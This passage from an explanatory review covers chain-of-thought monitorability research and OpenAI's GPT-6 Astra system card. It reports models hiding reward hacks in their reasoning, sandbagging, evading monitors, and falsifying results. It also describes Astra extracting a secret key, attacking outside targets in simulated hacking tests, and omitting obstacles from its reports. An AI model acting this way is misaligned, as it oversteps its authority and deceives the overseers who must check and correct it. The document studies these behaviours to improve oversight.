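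The method requires a second training run and causes more false alarms. On the judging task, models with a *correct* reward learned to write that they should score the answers as close to a tie as possible regardless of quality, and the monitor wrongly flagged this as misconduct. Each description concerns one reward, and the results come from further questions on the same tasks, so they do not show that a model trained this way would reveal a different cheat on a new task.

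### Disclosing how monitorable models are

Outsiders can't tell whether any of these countermeasures is needed, or has worked, unless developers publish measurements. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers report five things:

- Access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture
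- A legibility score from 0 to 4
- Results from several tests of faithfulness, before and after the later stages of training
- The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor
- How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone

Davies and Bearman chose these five from 21 candidates, scoring each on qualities such as informativeness and ease of reporting. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but at least one developer has reported each. Reporting them should therefore be only a modest burden, apart from the risk that competitors could learn from leaked reasoning or architectural details.

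Anwar and colleagues trained models to exploit a faulty scorer, and those models wrote almost perfectly legible text, so a legibility score would not have flagged them. The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses would be more informative, as long as the tests include the relevant kind of cheating. The five proposed disclosures leave out the share of training in which graders saw the reasoning, the figure that allowed outsiders to criticise Anthropic.

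Li and colleagues propose a reporting standard that calls for separate evidence on whether people can access the reasoning, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, whether researchers can trace that computation to a compact mechanism, and whether a monitor can detect the behaviour in question. Their experiments show why one kind of evidence can't replace another. In their study of security flaws, language-model judges did poorly, but measurements of activations still gave evidence of relevant internal states. When a prompt contained a hint from a supposed authority, a monitor could detect which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

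Neither proposal has a measured effect on monitorability. Davies and Bearman hope that publication will hurt a developer's reputation if it lets monitorability decline, and will assure each developer that its competitors are also making sacrifices to preserve it. They acknowledge that reputation may not be enough, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and released it anyway. They also leave the choice of tests to each developer, which lets the tests improve and makes them harder to game, but makes companies' figures harder to compare.

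### Caught more often, with the same goals

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways reasoning can become more informative. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before but writes down what it is doing. In *replacement*, it shifts to a different kind of reasoning, which changes its behaviour. Their training objective does not favour either one.

After the new training stage, a small model's reasoning became a better guide to whether its answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, would be unsafe, though it gave unsafe answers about as often as before. A monitor reading the reasoning predicted whether an answer would be unsafe with 66 per cent accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe answers), up from 61 per cent. The model gave unsafe answers 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 21.9 per cent before the new stage.

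Yan and Hewitt's models show the same pattern on a larger scale. They violated the instruction in 87 per cent of runs on average before they learned to describe their reward, and in 79 per cent afterwards. Given the detection rates, the monitor would miss roughly 710 violations in 1,000 runs before the training and 120 after it. The training would therefore make an overseer who blocks every flagged output much better protected, but the models would still try to violate the instruction in almost four out of five runs.

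Replacement is the better result, but it too is weak evidence about the model's underlying dispositions. The model that had hidden its cheating on programming tests began to write more honest code. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues combined the reasoning of one version of the model with the code-writing of the other. The improvement came mainly from the new reasoning. Given the same chain of thought, the two versions wrote similar code, as the constraint was meant to ensure. The retrained model had therefore become less likely to start reasoning toward a cheat, but it would probably still cheat if something led it to reason in the old way.

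Fuller reasoning is most valuable when a developer uses it to find the cause of a problem. For example, a developer who learns that a model's coding reward is inverted could train the model to announce its bugs so that a monitor catches them, or could correct the reward and train the model to write working programs.

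## GPT-6 Astra: fewer violations in tests, less readable reasoning

Yan and Hewitt's models became much easier to monitor but misbehaved almost as often as before. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, showed nearly the opposite pattern. In most of OpenAI's tests it broke far fewer restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a monitor could learn less from its chain of thought about what it was doing. This loss of monitorability also affects how much we can conclude from its good behaviour.

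### What the behavioural tests measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of whether an agent respects limits on what it may do. OpenAI ran most of them without the finished product's safeguards.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused command | Retrying a command that a second model has just blocked, or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
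| Warnings | Looking for another way past an access error or a policy notice | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted weakness outside the task when stuck on a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left on the board, such as to disclose private data | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
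| Office work, with rules on when to ask the user | As above | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Doing something a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The two rows on office work show quite different improvements. Users get the rules by default, so the fall from 8.0 to 3.0 per cent is closer to what they would notice. But Astra without the rules still did better than Sol with them, which suggests that its training changed more than how well it follows one set of instructions.

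OpenAI built the tests on refused commands and warnings after Astra had finished training, so training could not have included them. OpenAI designed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face break-in and did not create training tasks to match it, though training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that Astra's better behaviour carries over to new situations. Apollo Research found a similar improvement in a simulated research task, where Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

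For the last row of the table, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra each redo the final turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's. In one of those 34, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

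Astra did badly on a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Its tactics included inventing fake identities and making legitimate contributions first to win the developers' trust. The attacks were simulated and harmed nobody, but the results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that Astra stays within its task.

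### Shorter reasoning that leaves more out

OpenAI tested monitorability under ordinary conditions, where it did nothing to change what the model revealed, and under adversarial conditions, where it gave the model a reason to evade monitoring. For the ordinary tests, it used evaluations Guan and colleagues had assembled. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions also did worse with Astra, but one that saw only actions did better.

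Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol, with more of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap between the two models disappeared. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on the health questions that include the patient's own guess at a diagnosis. The guess shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on what looked like independent grounds.

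On coding tasks that the model could pass only by breaking a rule, Astra also often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording is necessarily deliberate. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases of unclear meaning. Astra's reasoning is therefore less informative mainly because of its content, and only partly because it is harder to read.

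Part of the improvement for monitors that see only actions is genuine, since on two tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged that something in the prompt had influenced them. But on another test, Astra was easier to catch because it hid leaked figures more clumsily than Sol did.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misbehaviour, Astra could often evade monitors that read only its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's production monitoring. A specialised monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly all the sabotage. The exception that worries OpenAI most is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, because an agent's actions may look the same as in an honest failure. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

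Another experiment falls between ordinary and adversarial conditions. OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught substantially fewer attacks, whereas it had caught all of them without the warning. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack even with the warning.

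Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to reason in text and merely tending to, which helps explain these results. Astra tends to write less down, but it apparently can't disguise reasoning that it needs to do in text. When OpenAI asked it to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during a coding task, Astra solved them, but the monitor detected the mathematics every time.

However, Astra needs written reasoning for fewer tasks than Sol did. In AISI's tests without written reasoning, Sol solved mathematics problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes about half the time. Astra had the same success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, though AISI warns that it may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI does not plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but the model can skip reasoning on its own, as it did in some of the honeypot attacks.

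Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about the text 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the history question in the prompt. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then gave the right answer. As recently as March, OpenAI had said it was reassuring that models could not control their chains of thought in this way.

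### Recurrent depth

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra's network with a method called *recurrent depth*, or a "looped Transformer", and that safety experts were alarmed. An ordinary Transformer runs through its layers once for each token. With recurrent depth, some of the layers run several times before the network produces a token, and each repeat takes the previous pass's output as its input.

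The earlier example of a network with 60 layers, each able to do one step of a problem, shows why this could matter for monitoring. A problem with 200 dependent steps needs at least four passes, so the network must write at least three intermediate tokens before its answer. If 20 of the layers run three times each, a single pass covers 40 + (20 × 3) = 100 steps, and one intermediate token is enough. If they run nine times each, a pass covers 220 steps, so the network can do all 200 as lists of numbers and answer without writing any intermediate tokens.

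The loops reuse the same weights, so the network can perform more steps without becoming larger. Fortune describes this as a considerable gain in efficiency at a time when businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to use more looping.

Astra seems to use only a little looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said publicly that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 were the 60-layer network in the example, Astra could do at most 120 steps in a pass and would still have to write out some of its reasoning on a 200-step problem. A developer could get the same depth by stacking more ordinary layers. Sebastian Raschka, an independent researcher who wrote a detailed explanation of looped Transformers, questions whether looping has anything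 to do with hiding chains of thought.

### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI said in September that it was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its reasoning. The company was fairly confident that no significant part of training had graded the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not explain the gain. It also found that control rose along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. According to Gizmodo, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability, attributed the fall in monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent.

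In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives a fuller list of causes. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They also work in more complex settings, where reasoning blends into tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between text they train on and text they mean to leave alone. This resembles the spillover from outputs that Drori and colleagues demonstrated, so Astra's reasoning may have been under indirect pressure even if nobody graded it.

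Outside critics doubted that greater intelligence could explain such a large drop in one generation. In March, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, but Astra's control increased during it. Something in the training or the data may therefore have changed, possibly the addition of text about monitoring, from which Haskins and colleagues' models learned to leave things out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research inferred from the early reports that Astra's recurrence was limited. He was more worried that developers would now increase it until models did most of their reasoning outside the text. He said his own investigation of the Hugging Face attack had relied heavily on chains of thought, and that such a model would have greatly undermined it.

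By November, OpenAI had published a more detailed account, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. These findings are compatible with the September system card, in which OpenAI ruled out architecture only as an explanation for the gain in control. They are harder to reconcile with the broader claim that architecture played no part in the loss of monitorability. They also don't show that recurrent depth was responsible for that loss in Astra. Showing that would require comparing two versions of the model, trained the same way, with and without the loops.

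OpenAI's explanation is more worrying, if it is right. A developer can stop using loops, but if greater intelligence makes models harder to monitor, the problem will grow as models become more capable.

### Two readings of the same results

One reading is that Astra is safer because good behaviour matters more than readable reasoning. Harm comes from misbehaviour that the monitor misses, so an agent that misbehaves less can be as safe with a worse monitor. In the office tests with rules, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 80 of every 1,000 runs and Astra in 30. A monitor that missed 10 per cent of Sol's failures would let 8 through, and one that missed a quarter of Astra's would let through slightly fewer. OpenAI takes roughly this view. It calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm, adds that "There is no substitute for this", and treats monitoring as an additional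 layer.

A more sceptical reading is that nobody can be sure about the 30. An agent may pass a test because it respects the restriction or only because it has recognised the test. Its reasoning is one of the few places where the difference might show. Astra's reasoning has become less revealing, so a pass with nothing suspicious in the text is weaker evidence that it respects the restriction than it was for Sol. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

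The sceptical reading is stronger for some tests than for others. An attack on the honeypot leaves traces whatever the agent writes, so Astra's score of zero is good evidence that it did not attack, and only its reason for not attacking is in doubt. The results of the replayed coding tasks are more open to doubt, because OpenAI used the chain of thought to judge whether the model had misbehaved. Still, serious flags fell from 73 to 34, and if serious misbehaviour was as common as before, the monitor must have caught less than half the share of cases it previously caught. That seems unlikely when the cases involve visible acts such as extracting a key or rewriting a safeguard. Milder flags fell from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks, and a 30 per cent drop in the share caught would explain the whole difference. Some of these flags concern deception and concealed uncertainty, which are harder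 to detect from actions alone.

Researchers could distinguish between the two readings using evidence from real use, but not using more passes on similar tests. If logs of Astra's actions in ordinary work, judged without relying on its reasoning, showed violations about as rarely as the tests did, the sceptical reading would be much less convincing. Researchers could also repeat Anthropic's Mythos Preview experiment on Astra, suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. If Astra still left the honeypot alone, recognising the test would be a poor explanation for its restraint.

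Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, its worst result is less alarming. AISI was running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on 22 September, provides a partial comparison. OpenAI trained it on the same types of data as Astra, but it has much less control over its reasoning, scoring 23.2 per cent on the measure where Astra scored 60.9. It also showed no sign of evading the monitor in the experiment where Astra wrote less after learning that one was present. Yet GPT-6 Sol also left the honeypot alone in every run. Lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason, since GPT-5.6 Sol is about equally good at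 hacking and attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs. Astra's unusual control over its reasoning therefore isn't needed to explain why it never attacked the honeypot, which modestly favours the optimistic reading. The comparison doesn't rule out that both models recognised the test. GPT-6 Sol also followed the message board's improper instructions in 11 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

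### Whether the trend continued

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi quotes the main findings from its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

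Monitorability therefore kept falling in at least some tests, this time without a matching improvement in behaviour. Zvi argues that unchanged scores amount to a decline, because evaluations become more misleading as models become more capable. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most. This prediction goes further than the quoted results, in which monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still worked. But OpenAI's November study also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

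OpenAI had already said in September that Astra's results showed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a layered approach in which the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour during internal use, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment for the public release.

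In the Astra system card, OpenAI also promised not to let monitoring degrade further "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that alignment generalises. Gizmodo pointed out that the company did not explain how it might define the limit. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was harder to monitor in some tests. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how close that model came to the limit.
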